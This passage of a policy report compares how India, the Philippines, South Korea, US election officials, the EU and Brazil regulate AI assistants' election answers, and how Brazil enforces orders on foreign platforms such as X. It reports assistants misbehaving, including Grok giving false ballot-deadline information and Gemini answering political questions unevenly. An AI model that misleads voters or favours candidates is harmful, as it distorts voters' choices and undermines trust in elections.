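India's IT ministry amended the rules under the IT Act in February 2026. Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026) reports that, from 20 February, the deadline for companies to remove unlawful content after a notice fell from 36 hours to three. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that the amendment requires synthetic material to carry labels and information about its origin.

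A three-hour deadline makes sense for a fake recording that tells people the polls have closed, but less so for a satirical video, because someone has to understand the joke and check the law before deciding whether to remove it. In *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, Singh (2026) warns that companies may rely more on automated systems and so remove lawful parody or political commentary.

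The amendment covers synthetic content, which the ministry defines as realistic audio, visual or audio-visual material that AI or algorithms made or changed. An assistant's fake photograph of a candidate can therefore need a label, but its written advice to vote for that candidate does not. Items I and II of Brazil's recommendation ban have almost the opposite priority, since they are mainly about advice.

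The ministry also dropped its draft requirement that labels cover 10% of the visible area, and instead required "prominent" labels. The ECI had copied the 10% figure two days after the draft appeared, and kept it in 2026. A campaign's video may therefore comply with the ministry's rules but break the ECI's. The ECI should either adopt the ministry's wording or explain why election videos need larger labels.

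### The Karnataka ruling

X challenged the wider removal system in the Karnataka High Court in March 2025. According to JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025), X argued that Parliament had already provided a procedure for blocking content, with safeguards, in section 69A. X said that section 79 only determines when a company loses its protection, and that officials may not use it as a second blocking power without those safeguards.

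On 24 September 2025, Justice M. Nagaprasanna dismissed X's petition. LiveLaw's *'Social Media Must Be Regulated'* (2025) reports that X had asked the court to declare that section 79(3)(b) gives officials no power to issue blocking orders. According to Anand, Bhatnagar and Dubey's *Due Diligence over Due Process?*, the judge held that the rule behind the notices imposed a valid duty of care on companies and was neither vague nor arbitrary. Digital Policy Alert's *Karnataka High Court dismissed X Corp’s writ petition* adds that he considered Sahyog a lawful administrative mechanism.

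The judge had little sympathy for X's free-speech arguments. South First's *Karnataka High Court dismisses X Corp’s plea challenging Union government’s blocking orders* (2025) quotes him as calling social media a "modern amphitheater of ideas" that still needs regulation. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC’s decision upholding Sahyog portal* criticises the 351-page judgment for "paying lip service" to the constitutional limits on restricting speech.

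X has the better argument about the text, since a clause that withdraws a protection is an unlikely place for a power to give orders. X can also cite *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), in which the Supreme Court read section 79(3)(b) narrowly and held that notices must relate to the constitution's grounds for restricting speech. Those grounds do not include fair elections. If the precedent applies, officials can still use section 79 against a defamatory deepfake, but not against a post that only breaks the Model Code. Nagaprasanna thought that *Shreya Singhal* concerned an older version of the rules and did not settle the matter.

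X appealed, disputing the judge's finding that it intended to defy Indian law and pointing out that it had complied with 26,641 of the 29,118 government removal requests it received in the first half of 2025. LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of ‘Sahyog’ portal takedown process before Karnataka HC* gives the compliance rate as 91.49%. Such a high rate counts against the accusation of defiance, though it may also raise doubts about how carefully X examined each request.

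In August 2026 the Supreme Court of India paused the High Court cases about Sahyog. Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that the government wanted to move four cases from Karnataka and Bombay to the Supreme Court. The central question is whether section 79(3)(b) is constitutional, according to Hindustan Times' *SC stays pleas in HCs against Sahyog portal* (2026). The pause stopped X's appeal but left the Karnataka ruling in place, so officials could keep sending notices.

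The Bombay High Court also indefinitely postponed the comedian Kunal Kamra's challenge to the Sahyog portal (Free Press Journal, *Bombay HC Adjourns Kunal Kamra’s Plea Against Sahyog Portal Sine Die*). In a separate case about deepfakes, X asked the Gujarat High Court on 14 August to change a direction to join the portal (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026).

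### Who controls the removals

The ECI is independent of the government but uses a removal system that is not. Singh (2026), in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, reports that officials use section 79(3)(b) with little transparency to make companies take down posts, and that users have little legal recourse. Voters may be unable to tell whether a post disappeared because the Commission thought it endangered an election or because a ministry disliked it.

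This became a more serious concern in October 2026, when opposition parties and a pressure group called the Cockroach Janta Party protested in Delhi. They demanded Gyanesh Kumar's resignation and alleged that the Commission's revision of the electoral rolls had illegally removed 130 million people. *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026), by the digital-rights group SFLC.in, documents restrictions on posts about the protests. It attributes the wider crackdown to Delhi Police and the government, so it is not evidence that the ECI ordered the restrictions. But it shows why a power to remove election speech needs close supervision, because people use that speech to criticise the election authority as well as the candidates.

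The system would also work badly against assistants. Section 79, like Brazil's law on platform liability, is about users' posts. If it never protected an assistant's answers, threatening to withdraw that protection would have no force. The government would need to show that the answer broke some other law, such as defamation law, which would be hard if the answer was a polite recommendation.

### A Gemini answer about Narendra Modi

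The IT ministry addressed AI models and elections in March 2024, after a dispute about Google's Gemini. In February a user had asked the assistant whether Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist, but it was more cautious when the user asked the same about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior IT minister, wrote on X that the answer violated India's IT rules and several provisions of criminal law. Google said that it had worked quickly to fix the problem and that Gemini was not always reliable on political topics.

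On 1 March the ministry sent companies an advisory with three demands that were unusual for the time:

- Their AI models and other systems must not permit bias or discrimination, or threaten the integrity of the electoral process.
- They must get the government's explicit permission before offering an "under-testing" or unreliable AI model to Indian users.
- They must report to the ministry within 15 days on what they had done.

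Start-ups and investors objected strongly to the permission requirement. Chandrasekhar said it was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission and reporting requirements. Companies still had to warn users that unreliable models might give wrong answers, and the clause about bias and elections stayed.

That clause is the closest Indian equivalent to Brazil's recommendation ban. It is broader, because it covers bias of any kind, and much vaguer. An assistant that ranked parties for a voter might be biased, or it might be applying the voter's own criteria fairly, and the ministry did not explain how to tell the difference. The clause also had weaker legal support than the TSE's resolution. The ministry presented the advisory as guidance on companies' existing duties under the IT rules, and the threatened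 penalties came from those rules and the IT Act, but the rules mainly cover what users post.

The bigger problem was that the advisory came from a ministry in Modi's government when Modi was about to seek a third term. The day after the first advisory, the BJP named Chandrasekhar as its candidate for the Thiruvananthapuram parliamentary seat. Even if the advisory was sensible, a candidate's department was telling companies how their assistants should behave in his own election. The ECI would have been better placed to issue it, though it would still have needed a firmer legal basis than article 324.

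Google restricted the election questions that Gemini would answer in India that same month. In December 2023, it had announced a similar restriction for the American election, so the dispute with the ministry may have sped up a decision that the company was already likely to make.

The ministry has remained the main Indian authority dealing with assistants. In March 2025 it contacted X after Grok answered Indian users with Hindi slang and abuse, sometimes in replies about politicians. In January 2026 it gave X 72 hours to report on how it would stop Grok from producing obscene images. Both interventions targeted what an assistant produced, though neither was about elections. The ECI has no comparable record of intervening over assistants' output.

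### The Philippines and South Korea

The Philippines' Commission on Elections (COMELEC) wrote binding AI rules for the May 2025 elections. Its Resolution 11064, adopted in September 2024, required candidates and parties to register the websites and social media accounts they used for campaigning and to disclose their use of AI in campaign material. It also banned deepfakes and fake accounts that spread false information about candidates or the election.

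COMELEC threatens heavier penalties than the ECI. It can treat serious violations as election offences, which carry one to six years in prison under the country's election code, disqualification from public office and loss of the right to vote. Registration also makes enforcement simpler, because a candidate can't easily deny responsibility for a video on an account they have declared as their own. But the rules are for people who campaign, and an assistant is not a candidate's account, so its provider has nothing to register.

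South Korea's legislature wrote the main rule, and the National Election Commission (NEC) enforces it. A December 2023 amendment to the Public Official Election Act bans realistic AI-made sound, images and video in election campaigning for the 90 days before a vote. Before that period, campaigners may use such material if they label it. Breaking the 90-day ban can bring up to seven years in prison or a fine of 10 million to 50 million won (up to roughly US$35,000).

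The NEC searches for violations itself and asks websites to delete them. It found 388 deepfakes in the 2024 general election campaign. Korean campaigns have less freedom than Indian ones because labeling a deepfake does not make it lawful during the 90 days. Indian campaigns may use AI video throughout the campaign as long as they label it and don't deceive anyone.

South Korea's statute gives the NEC a more secure legal basis for its AI rules than the TSE or the ECI has. But it has the same gap as India's rules, because it covers sound, images and video used to campaign and doesn't cover a written answer to a voter's question. The legislature could have included assistants with far less legal difficulty than the TSE faced.

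### Five secretaries of state and Grok

In the United States, election officials got an AI assistant changed, though they had no power to order it. President Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, Grok was giving users the false information that the deadline to change the names on the ballot had passed in nine states, which suggested that Kamala Harris could not replace Biden on those ballots. Only paying X subscribers could use Grok at the time, but they shared its answer on social media, where many more people saw it.

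Election officials complained to X, but Grok kept giving the wrong answer until 31 July. On 5 August the secretaries of state of Minnesota, Michigan, New Mexico, Pennsylvania and Washington, who oversee elections in their states, wrote to X's owner, Elon Musk. They asked X to have Grok send users with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the national association of secretaries of state. They pointed out that OpenAI already did this with ChatGPT.

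By late August Grok was showing a notice before its answers to election questions. The notice directed users to Vote.gov, a federal government site, instead of the site in the letter. The secretaries welcomed the change.

The secretaries' success depended on favourable conditions. Anyone could check the deadlines, so X had no good argument that the answer was right, and a notice was easy to add. A complaint that Grok slightly favoured one candidate would have been harder to make, because X could have disputed both the measurement and what neutrality means. Even with the notice, Grok could still give a wrong answer below it.

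Unlike Brazil's ban, the secretaries' request for more information let X comply without making Grok refuse political questions. The request also avoided a dispute over the First Amendment to the US constitution, which would make an American law against recommending candidates very difficult to defend.

The letter did not solve the general problem. ABC News' *Should you ask AI about voting?* (2026) reported in July that election officials were still working out how to respond to voters who asked ChatGPT or Claude about election dates, and that some saw this as an opportunity. On the eve of the November midterms, McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. Officials can write another letter each time, but this works only if someone notices the error and the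 company is willing to fix it.

### Other authorities

Some of the strongest action on assistants in Europe has come from bodies that do not run elections. After its chatbot tests, the Dutch data protection authority warned voters but did not issue an order to providers. The European Commission has more power. In May 2024, before the European Parliament elections, it legally required Microsoft to provide internal documents about the risks of generative AI in its Bing search engine, including false answers. Microsoft faced a fine of up to 1% of its annual income for failing to reply.

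The European Commission could demand information about Bing's assistant because EU law requires very large platforms and search engines to assess and reduce risks to elections. The law covered the assistant as part of the search engine, so a standalone assistant would not automatically have had the same duties. The Commission's power to demand information resembles the TSE's direct supervision, but the fine for ignoring a demand is much larger.

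NDI describes regulation of generative AI in elections as "nascent in most regions of the world", with no uniform international standards. It also finds that AI companies have had only limited constructive contact with election experts. The table compares the main approaches.

| Country | Body | Who must comply | Are an assistant's answers covered? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | TSE | Providers of AI systems, as well as campaigns and platforms | Yes, including recommendations that users request | Court orders with daily fines; no specific fine for breaking the recommendation ban |
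| India | ECI | Parties, candidates and campaign staff; platforms for removals | No, except perhaps misleading public replies such as Grok's on X | Reprimands and campaigning bans for politicians; for platforms, it relies on the IT Act |
| India | IT ministry | Online platforms and companies offering AI models | Partly: the 2024 advisory on bias covers them, but the 2026 rules on synthetic content exclude text | Possible loss of legal protection or prosecution; the advisory's own force is doubtful |
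| Philippines | COMELEC | Candidates, parties and others who campaign | No | One to six years in prison and disqualification for election offences |
| South Korea | NEC | Anyone who campaigns with realistic AI sound, images or video | No | Up to seven years in prison or a fine of up to 50 million won |
| United States | Five secretaries of state | Nobody; they sent X a request | Yes, for false voting information | None |
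| European Union | European Commission | Very large platforms and search engines | Partly, when the assistant is part of such a service | Fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |

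## Conflicts over jurisdiction

Brazil's election rules bind companies whose engineers, servers and owners are mostly abroad. Lawyers distinguish three powers over such companies: making rules for them, giving them orders, and enforcing those orders. The TSE has a good claim to make rules for any assistant that voters use in Brazil. It can easily give orders to a company with a Brazilian subsidiary, but not to one without. It may need help from banks, internet providers or the Supreme Federal Court to enforce an order.

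### Making rules for a foreign service

States ordinarily regulate what companies offer on their territory, wherever the companies are based. Judge Renata Gil, the TSE's director of international affairs, told The Brazilian Report that a company that operates and profits in Brazil has to know Brazilian law. The United States also applies election law to foreigners, forbidding them to spend money to influence American elections.

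A rule that changes what people see in other countries is harder to justify. The US House Judiciary Committee's staff report *The Attack on Free Speech Abroad* (2026) criticises Brazilian judges for ordering platforms to remove accounts worldwide, including those of US residents. Governments sometimes defend such orders by pointing to virtual private networks (VPNs), which let a user in Brazil appear to be in another country, but the report calls this defence a pretext.

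The recommendation ban avoids most of this problem because a provider can apply it only to users in Brazil. Meta appears to have done something similar with images. *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil's Runoff Presidential Election* (Dias, 2026) reports that Meta AI refused to draw Lula for users in Brazil but drew him for users abroad or on a VPN. A Brazilian voter could therefore use a VPN to get around the ban, but few people would go to that trouble for a voting recommendation.

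### Giving a foreign company an order

Brazil's Civil Procedure Code treats a foreign company as domiciled in Brazil if it has a branch, agency or subsidiary there. Companies often object that the subsidiary only sells advertising and can't change the service. X's Brazilian company made this argument in court in April 2024 and again in its 2026 compliance plan.

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of the Supreme Federal Court rejected this argument. According to Brasil de Fato, he said that the company was seeking "jurisdictional immunity", which Brazilian law does not provide for. He also pointed out that one of X's international operators was a shareholder in the Brazilian company. His reasoning puts local staff in a difficult position, because they may be unable to do what the court orders. But if the argument succeeded, a foreign company could earn money in a country through a subsidiary and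 ignore that country's courts.

If a provider has no company in Brazil, a court can send its order through the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering legal documents abroad. This can take months, while a complaint under article 96 is supposed to take about a week. Brazilian judges have therefore demanded that foreign companies name a legal representative in Brazil.

### The suspension of X in 2024

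The Supreme Federal Court suspended X in Brazil from 30 August to 8 October 2024, in a case that came from a criminal investigation, not from electoral law. People sometimes attribute the suspension to the TSE, partly because Moraes, who ordered it, had been the TSE's president until that June, and because it covered the last five weeks of campaigning before the first round of the municipal elections.

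A decision by Brazil's Supreme Federal Court (Supremo Tribunal Federal), posted on X's website, describes the investigation. Police suspected people of obstructing an inquiry into a criminal organisation and of inciting crime. The police cited announcements that Allan dos Santos, a blogger living in the United States, would start a project to expose police officers working on the court's cases.

Moraes ordered X to block several accounts and fined it when it refused. X called the orders illegal censorship. On 17 August X closed its Brazilian office, saying that Moraes had threatened to arrest its representative. MercoPress' *De Moraes keeps targeting X in Brazil* (2024) reports that he then gave Elon Musk, X's owner, 24 hours to appoint a new representative, and that the court posted the summons on X.

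X missed the deadline. Justice Zanin (2024) set out the conditions for ending the suspension in his vote: X had to obey all the orders in the case, pay its fines and name a representative. In his own vote, Moraes (2024) relied on the 2014 internet law. That law lists suspension as a penalty for breaking its rules on users' data, whereas X had disobeyed orders to block accounts. The five justices of the court's First Panel nevertheless upheld the suspension unanimously.

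Moraes used several levers against X:

- **Network blocking.** He ordered the telecoms regulator, Anatel, to have internet providers block X. Anatel had to contact about 20,000 of them.
- **App stores.** Lokmat Times reports that he told Apple and Google to remove the X app and block its use on phones. He suspended this part of the order the same day.
- **Users.** He set a daily fine of R$50,000 for people and companies that got around the block with a VPN. Justice Luiz Fux supported the suspension but, according to Brasil de Fato, objected to applying the decision indiscriminately to people who had taken no part in the case.
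- **Assets.** He froze the Brazilian bank accounts of X and of Starlink, the satellite-internet service of Musk's company SpaceX.

Freezing Starlink's accounts was the most controversial step. Moraes reasoned that X and Starlink formed one economic group because Musk controlled both. Starlink replied that it had nothing to do with X's fines and refused to block X while its accounts were frozen, but on 3 September it agreed to block it. Ten days later, Moraes had the banks transfer R$18.35 million to the government, about R$11 million of it from Starlink, and released the accounts.

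Starlink had a good objection, because SpaceX had other shareholders and had not disobeyed the orders to X. The objection would be weaker today because SpaceX bought xAI, which owned both X and Grok, in February 2026. A court would no longer need to rely on Musk's personal control to connect Starlink with Grok.

Network blocking was less reliable. On 18 September many Brazilians could use X again because it had moved its traffic to Cloudflare, a company whose network carries many other websites. Internet providers could not easily block X's new addresses without blocking some of those sites too. X said it had restored access by accident, but Moraes threatened it with a fine of R$5 million a day.

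Two days later X named a lawyer, Rachel Villa Nova Conceição, as its representative. Congresso em Foco reports that Moraes wanted documents proving that the appointment was valid and that X had obeyed his decisions. X eventually paid fines totaling about R$28.6 million, and Moraes ended the suspension on 8 October, two days after the first round of voting.

It is difficult to say which pressure mattered most, because by the time X gave in, it had lost its Brazilian audience and advertising for three weeks, and the banks had already transferred the money for its earlier fines. A company is more likely to obey if it has a lot to lose in Brazil. Rumble, an American video platform, had a much smaller business there than X. Supremo Tribunal Federal's *PET 9935* (2025) records that on 19 February 2025 Moraes gave Rumble 48 hours to prove that it had a legal representative, or face immediate suspension.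 Rumble refused, and he suspended it on 21 February.

### If a provider ignored the TSE

If the TSE orders the provider of a popular assistant to stop recommending candidates and the provider refuses, the court can impose daily fines and collect them from any Brazilian accounts the provider has. It can also order the provider's Brazilian customers, such as advertisers, to pay the court instead of the provider.

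The TSE's power to block the whole assistant is less certain. Article 57-I of the Elections Law allows suspensions for unlawful content, starting at 24 hours. The TSE's 2022 resolution on disinformation let the court's president suspend an entire platform for up to 24 hours if it repeatedly disobeyed orders under that resolution. Neither clearly authorises a 39-day suspension for an assistant's opinions. Fernando Neisser, an electoral lawyer, told Courthouse News that a TSE resolution cannot create a new penalty.

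However, the TSE has benefited from the Supreme Federal Court's powers before. In December 2021 the TSE's president wrote to Telegram, a messaging service with no representative in Brazil, about disinformation and got no answer. In March 2022 Moraes ordered Telegram's suspension in a separate Supreme Federal Court case. He withdrew the suspension two days later, after Telegram had apologised, named a representative and carried out the outstanding orders. Within a week Telegram had joined the TSE's programme against disinformation.

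A provider thinking of ignoring the TSE would have to take that possibility seriously, particularly since three justices sit on both courts. But the X and Telegram cases involved criminal investigations, and disobeying a rule about recommendations is less serious.

Blocking an assistant would also do more collateral damage. Most people use ChatGPT for things unrelated to elections, and students and programmers would lose access because it had given someone else a voting recommendation. A judge should first try a narrower order, such as requiring the provider to refuse voting questions from Brazil. If that failed, the judge could order banks and card companies to stop processing Brazilian subscriptions, which would cost the provider money without cutting off its free users.

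### The American response

In July 2025, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio revoked the visas of Moraes, his "allies on the court" and their close relatives. Brazilian newspapers reported that the revocations covered eight of the eleven Supreme Federal Court justices. Kassio Nunes Marques and André Mendonça, who both took part in the TSE's 2026 AI decisions, were not among them.

On 30 July 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Moraes under the Global Magnitsky programme, which is meant for serious human-rights abuse and corruption. The sanctions froze any assets he had in the United States and barred Americans from doing business with him. The Treasury added his wife to the sanctions list in September and removed them both on 12 December 2025. Their removal did not restore the visas, because the State Department had revoked those separately.

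The trade dispute has lasted longer. The Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) opened an investigation in July 2025 under section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices. In its Federal Register notice, the USTR complained that Brazilian courts had secretly ordered platforms to remove thousands of posts. It also objected to the Supreme Federal Court's 2025 decision on platform liability.

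A year later, USTR (2026) announced a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods, starting on 22 July (EY, *USTR issues Notice of Action imposing 25% Section 301 tariffs*, 2026). USTR's *Fact Sheet* criticises Brazilian courts for fining American companies, restricting their access to assets and payment systems, and shutting down a site. A Brazilian court would need these same measures against an AI provider that defied its orders.

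Public Citizen's *Trump Admin Claims That Brazil’s Efforts to Fight Misinformation on Social Media* criticises the United States for using tariffs to punish rules against political misinformation. Those rules are part of the dispute, but USTR's investigation also covered ethanol, deforestation, corruption and Brazil's public payment system, Pix. USTR did not say how much of the 25% tariff was for each issue, so Brazil could change its treatment of platforms and still face a tariff.

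On 25 November 2026 the United States proposed a further 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft and a new one on sugar. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the tariffs were intended to "help bring Brazil to the table", according to Xinhua's *U.S. proposes new tariffs on Brazilian imports* (2026). The Brazilian government believes they are meant to protect big technology companies and get a deal on critical minerals, according to Diario de Pernambuco's *Governo brasileiro acredita que novo tarifaço dos EUA busca proteger big techs* (2026). Silva Santos's *Brazil Sees Big Tech Motive in US Jet Tariff* (2026) reports that the public can comment until 30 December.

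On 19 February 2025, Rumble and Trump Media, the company behind Truth Social, sued Moraes in a federal court in Florida. They argued that his orders to block accounts run from the United States violated the First Amendment. Six days later, Judge Mary Scriven refused their request for an emergency order. She found that nobody had properly served Moraes's orders in the United States or tried to enforce them there, so there was not yet any enforcement to block.

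That ruling did not restrain Moraes, but it implied that an order emailed from Brasília has no legal force in Florida. The TSE would have the same difficulty with an AI provider whose money and staff are all in the United States. American courts would probably not enforce its fines either, because most states' laws on recognising foreign judgments exclude fines and penalties.

### American reactions to the 2026 election rules

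The clearest American objection to the TSE's 2026 rules concerned social media, not assistants. On 16 August, X began filtering candidates' posts out of the "For You" feeds of people who did not follow them. Sarah B. Rogers, the US under secretary of state for public diplomacy, called this censorship. Gil answered in The Brazilian Report that the court was only asking X to stop recommending the posts, not to remove anything.

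Her answer works less well for AI assistants. A candidate's posts remain on X, where anyone can look for them, but if an assistant refuses to give a voter a recommendation, the voter cannot get one elsewhere in the same product.

X did not use Rogers's criticism as a reason to resist. Jornal de Brasília's *Autoridade do governo Trump acusa Brasil de censura após X alterar algoritmo* (2026) reports that the company said it was complying strictly with the resolution. Ten days later, the same newspaper's *Após descumprir regra, X atualiza algoritmo* (2026) reported that X had updated its algorithm after breaking the rule. The 2024 suspension may have made X more cooperative, though a filter for one country is also a much smaller demand than blocking a political ally's account.

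The wider dispute reached the election authorities in July, when two State Department officials, Riley Barnes and Samuel Samson, applied for visas to visit Brasília. *Brazil denies entry to Trump officials ahead of elections* (Vaid, 2026) reports that they wanted to meet electoral authorities, and that Brazil refused because it suspected an attempt to undermine the electoral system. The State Department called the visit routine. Even if it was, the TSE's dealings with American AI companies had by then become part of a dispute between two governments that the court could not settle.

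### An assistant with no Brazilian company

The court has considerably less leverage over a provider with no subsidiary, accounts or advertising business in Brazil. The provider's assistant may still have millions of Brazilian users, because anyone can open a website. The court can order Anatel to block the site, and it can order Apple and Google, which both have Brazilian subsidiaries, to remove the app. But it cannot collect a fine, so it must either tolerate the breach or cut off the service.

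Brazil has tried to close this gap with Decree 12.975, which President Lula signed in May 2026. BMA's *Novas regras do Marco Civil da Internet entram em vigor* (2026) reports that the decree took effect on 20 July and requires a legal representative in Brazil. But TozziniFreire's *Brasil* (2026) describes it as covering providers that carry other people's content, such as social networks, search engines and app stores, so an assistant that only writes its own answers may fall outside it.

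A small provider could also ignore the requirement. Those that earn nothing in Brazil are the most likely to do so, because a threat of suspension would not worry them much.

### An assistant inside another company's app

Many people reach an assistant through a messaging service, a browser or a phone's operating system. The recommendation ban applies to providers that "offer" AI systems, so it arguably covers both companies when one company's assistant appears in another's app. The resolution also doesn't define chatbots or large language models, as Tech Policy Press points out.

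If the assistant's developer has no presence in Brazil but the app's owner does, the court can order the owner to disconnect the assistant. The court could also ask OpenAI to withdraw access from a foreign start-up that sells a voting guide built on an OpenAI model.

A company ordered to disconnect an AI assistant may benefit from obeying. In January 2026 Brazil's competition authority, CADE, ordered Meta to suspend a policy that kept rival AI chatbots off WhatsApp. If the electoral court, the TSE, told Meta to disconnect a rival for recommending candidates, Meta would be removing a competitor that CADE had tried to protect. The TSE should therefore name the assistant and the breach precisely, and not leave Meta to decide which rivals comply.

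### An open-weight model on a voter's computer

A voter can download a model with public weights and run it at home. The developer then cannot see the questions, change the instructions or switch the model off. Nobody else has a record of the conversation, and there is no provider in Brazil to receive an order. A court could block the website that distributes the model, but existing copies would still work, and people could share them.

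The TSE probably does not need to worry much about this yet. Small models that run on an ordinary laptop often can't identify the current candidates unless the user connects them to a search tool. The most capable open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people use them through a company's servers. That company is a provider, so the ban applies to it.

The harder case is a Brazilian volunteer who puts a modified model online for free, instructed to support one candidate. The court can act against the volunteer, but someone else can copy the model and put it back online. Reposted deepfakes pose a similar problem. Tech Policy Press reports that TSE justices privately consider the current AI rules insufficient, partly because ordinary people can so easily make and spread deepfakes.

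### The TSE and the data protection agency

Several Brazilian authorities can also give the same provider instructions. Baker McKenzie (2026) explains that the new decrees on internet companies make the data protection agency, ANPD, responsible for regulating, supervising and enforcing the companies' duties. Those duties include acting on notices about unlawful content and managing wider risks. ANPD was still working out how to apply them when official campaigning began on 16 August. Its consultation closed the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert.

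ANPD also enforces Brazil's general data protection law, which covers assistants whether or not the decree does. In July 2024 it ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI or face a daily fine of R$50,000. In response, Meta switched off some of its generative-AI tools in Brazil. ANPD let it resume the training at the end of August under new conditions.

The two authorities' rules could conflict over conversation logs in an election case. The TSE may want a provider to keep users' questions about candidates so that the court can check for bias. Data protection law treats political opinions as sensitive and generally expects companies to keep no more personal data than they need. But it allows companies to use such data to meet a legal duty or in court proceedings, so a specific TSE order should prevail. A provider that kept every political conversation in case the court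 later asked for it would have a weaker defence. The TSE could usually avoid the problem by asking for refusal rates or logs without users' names.

### Four authorities and one company

The October dispute over Meta shows how quickly cases can overlap. Federal prosecutors opened an investigation on 14 October, the day before the TSE's urgent order on equal treatment, and filed a civil suit on 21 October, while that order was in force. Arnaudo (2026), in *In Brazil's Runoff, Lula Faces Bolsonaro, Trump—and Big Tech*, reports that the prosecutors sought a daily fine of R$500,000 for each account taken offline and more human review of Meta's decisions. The Ministry of Justice also asked ANPD to look into Meta.

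The prosecutors' suit and the TSE's rules encourage opposite mistakes. A platform can be liable under the TSE's 2024 rules if it does not immediately remove certain unlawful posts, while Meta could be liable under the suit for removing too much. A company can satisfy both by removing only unlawful posts, but it will have trouble with doubtful cases, especially if it has only minutes to decide.

The request to ANPD raises a different concern. It came from a ministry in Lula's government about a week before the run-off, and Lula was the candidate Meta had allegedly disadvantaged. The ministry may have had good grounds, but an election authority should handle such complaints during a campaign, even if ANPD has more technical staff.

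### Who decides when duties conflict

Brazil has no single rule for sorting out these duties. Electoral law has some priority, because the 2025 ruling on platform liability left it and the TSE's rules in place, and because a presidential decree cannot override the Elections Law. The constitutional procedure for disputes between courts depends on which courts are involved.

| Conflict | Who decides |
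|---|---|
| The TSE and another court both claim a case | The Supreme Federal Court |
| A local electoral judge and an ordinary judge both claim a case | The Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for most non-constitutional matters |
| ANPD gives an order that contradicts a TSE order | Normally a federal judge, if the provider challenges ANPD's order; but federal judges may not hear electoral cases |
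| The decree contradicts the Elections Law | The court hearing the case, which must follow the law |

This procedure works best when two courts claim the same case. It is less useful when courts hearing separate cases place competing demands on a provider, as could happen with the prosecutors' suit and the TSE's rules. The provider then has to obey both orders or appeal against one, and an appeal could easily outlast the campaign.

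In the meantime, a provider would be sensible to obey the TSE first, because its deadlines are shortest and its fines increase every day. It should also tell the other authority in writing why it cannot obey both, and ask the TSE to narrow its order. If neither authority gives way, the provider can take the conflict to the Supreme Federal Court.

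## What the precedent means for sector regulators and frontier models

Brazil had no general AI law when the TSE wrote rules for AI assistants, and it still has none. Its experience therefore tests whether a body responsible for one sector can regulate a general-purpose model by controlling the model's answers about that sector. If it can, medical and financial regulators could do the same without waiting for their legislatures to pass a general AI law.

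For this to work, software has to recognise questions about the sector, and providers have to constrain the answers without making the product worse for other users. The regulator also has to notice breaches, and its sanctions have to matter to the provider.

### Recognising election questions

A filter can easily recognise "who should I vote for?", but such questions are so rare that even a good filter can stop more harmless messages than requests for recommendations. Suppose again that one in a thousand of Brazil's 140 million daily ChatGPT messages asks for a voting recommendation, and that a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. Each day it would stop 133,000 requests for recommendations and about 1.4 million harmless messages, or more than ten harmless messages for each request. To stop only one harmless message for every ten requests, it could wrongly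 flag only about one harmless message in 10,000.

Providers can avoid most of this harm if the filter adds a stricter instruction about politics to the conversation instead of refusing requests itself. A wrongly flagged request for a cake recipe would then still get a recipe. In FGV's survey before the first round, the assistants discussed Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro but avoided recommending either, which suggests that this kind of restraint is possible.

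Meta's attempt to block all images of candidates was blunter and worked worse, since most requests for pictures of Flávio Bolsonaro got through. If Meta's account is right, its software could not reliably recognise one of the two most important names in the election.

There is no sign that the ban made assistants worse at programming or homework, but it does limit other political uses. For example, a teacher who wants a cartoon of both candidates for a civics lesson can't get one from an assistant that blocks every picture of them. That may be acceptable for a few weeks, but nobody has measured how much these uses are affected, and the recommendation ban has no end date.

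### Detecting breaches and making sanctions matter

The Brazilian model is weakest at detecting breaches. TSE staff and ITS Rio reached opposite conclusions about the assistants, partly because nobody had settled what counts as a breach. The court learned Meta AI's refusal rates only after a rival campaign noticed a problem, and campaigns would probably not notice an assistant that describes one candidate's record a little more warmly than the other's.

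The effect of the sanctions is harder to judge. Assistants seemed more careful about direct requests in October, after providers had filed their compliance plans, than in the spring. The tests differ too much to prove that the plans caused the change, but the timing is consistent with it. If large companies did respond, they were probably more worried about the court's attention than its fines. A company with no business in Brazil has little reason to worry about either.

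A weaker version of the claim therefore holds. A sector body can get large providers to fix failures that anyone can see, even without a general AI law. Brazil has not shown that such a body can tell whether an assistant's answers are fair.

### Six weeks for a rule, over three years for a bill

The obvious argument for sector oversight is that it is faster. The TSE adopted its ban on 2 March 2026, six weeks after opening its consultation. A general AI bill, PL 2338/2023, has been before Congress since 2023. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, after nearly 200 amendments (Brasil de Fato, 2024). A special committee in the Chamber of Deputies then held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

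In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote on the AI bill. According to *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026), he did so because deputies were still drafting the text and had to discuss it with the Senate first. In July, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (Startupi, 2026) reported that the bill would wait until after the elections, while companies had to meet the TSE's demands at once. On 1 October the bill was still in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached, according to *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (Senado Notícias, 2026).

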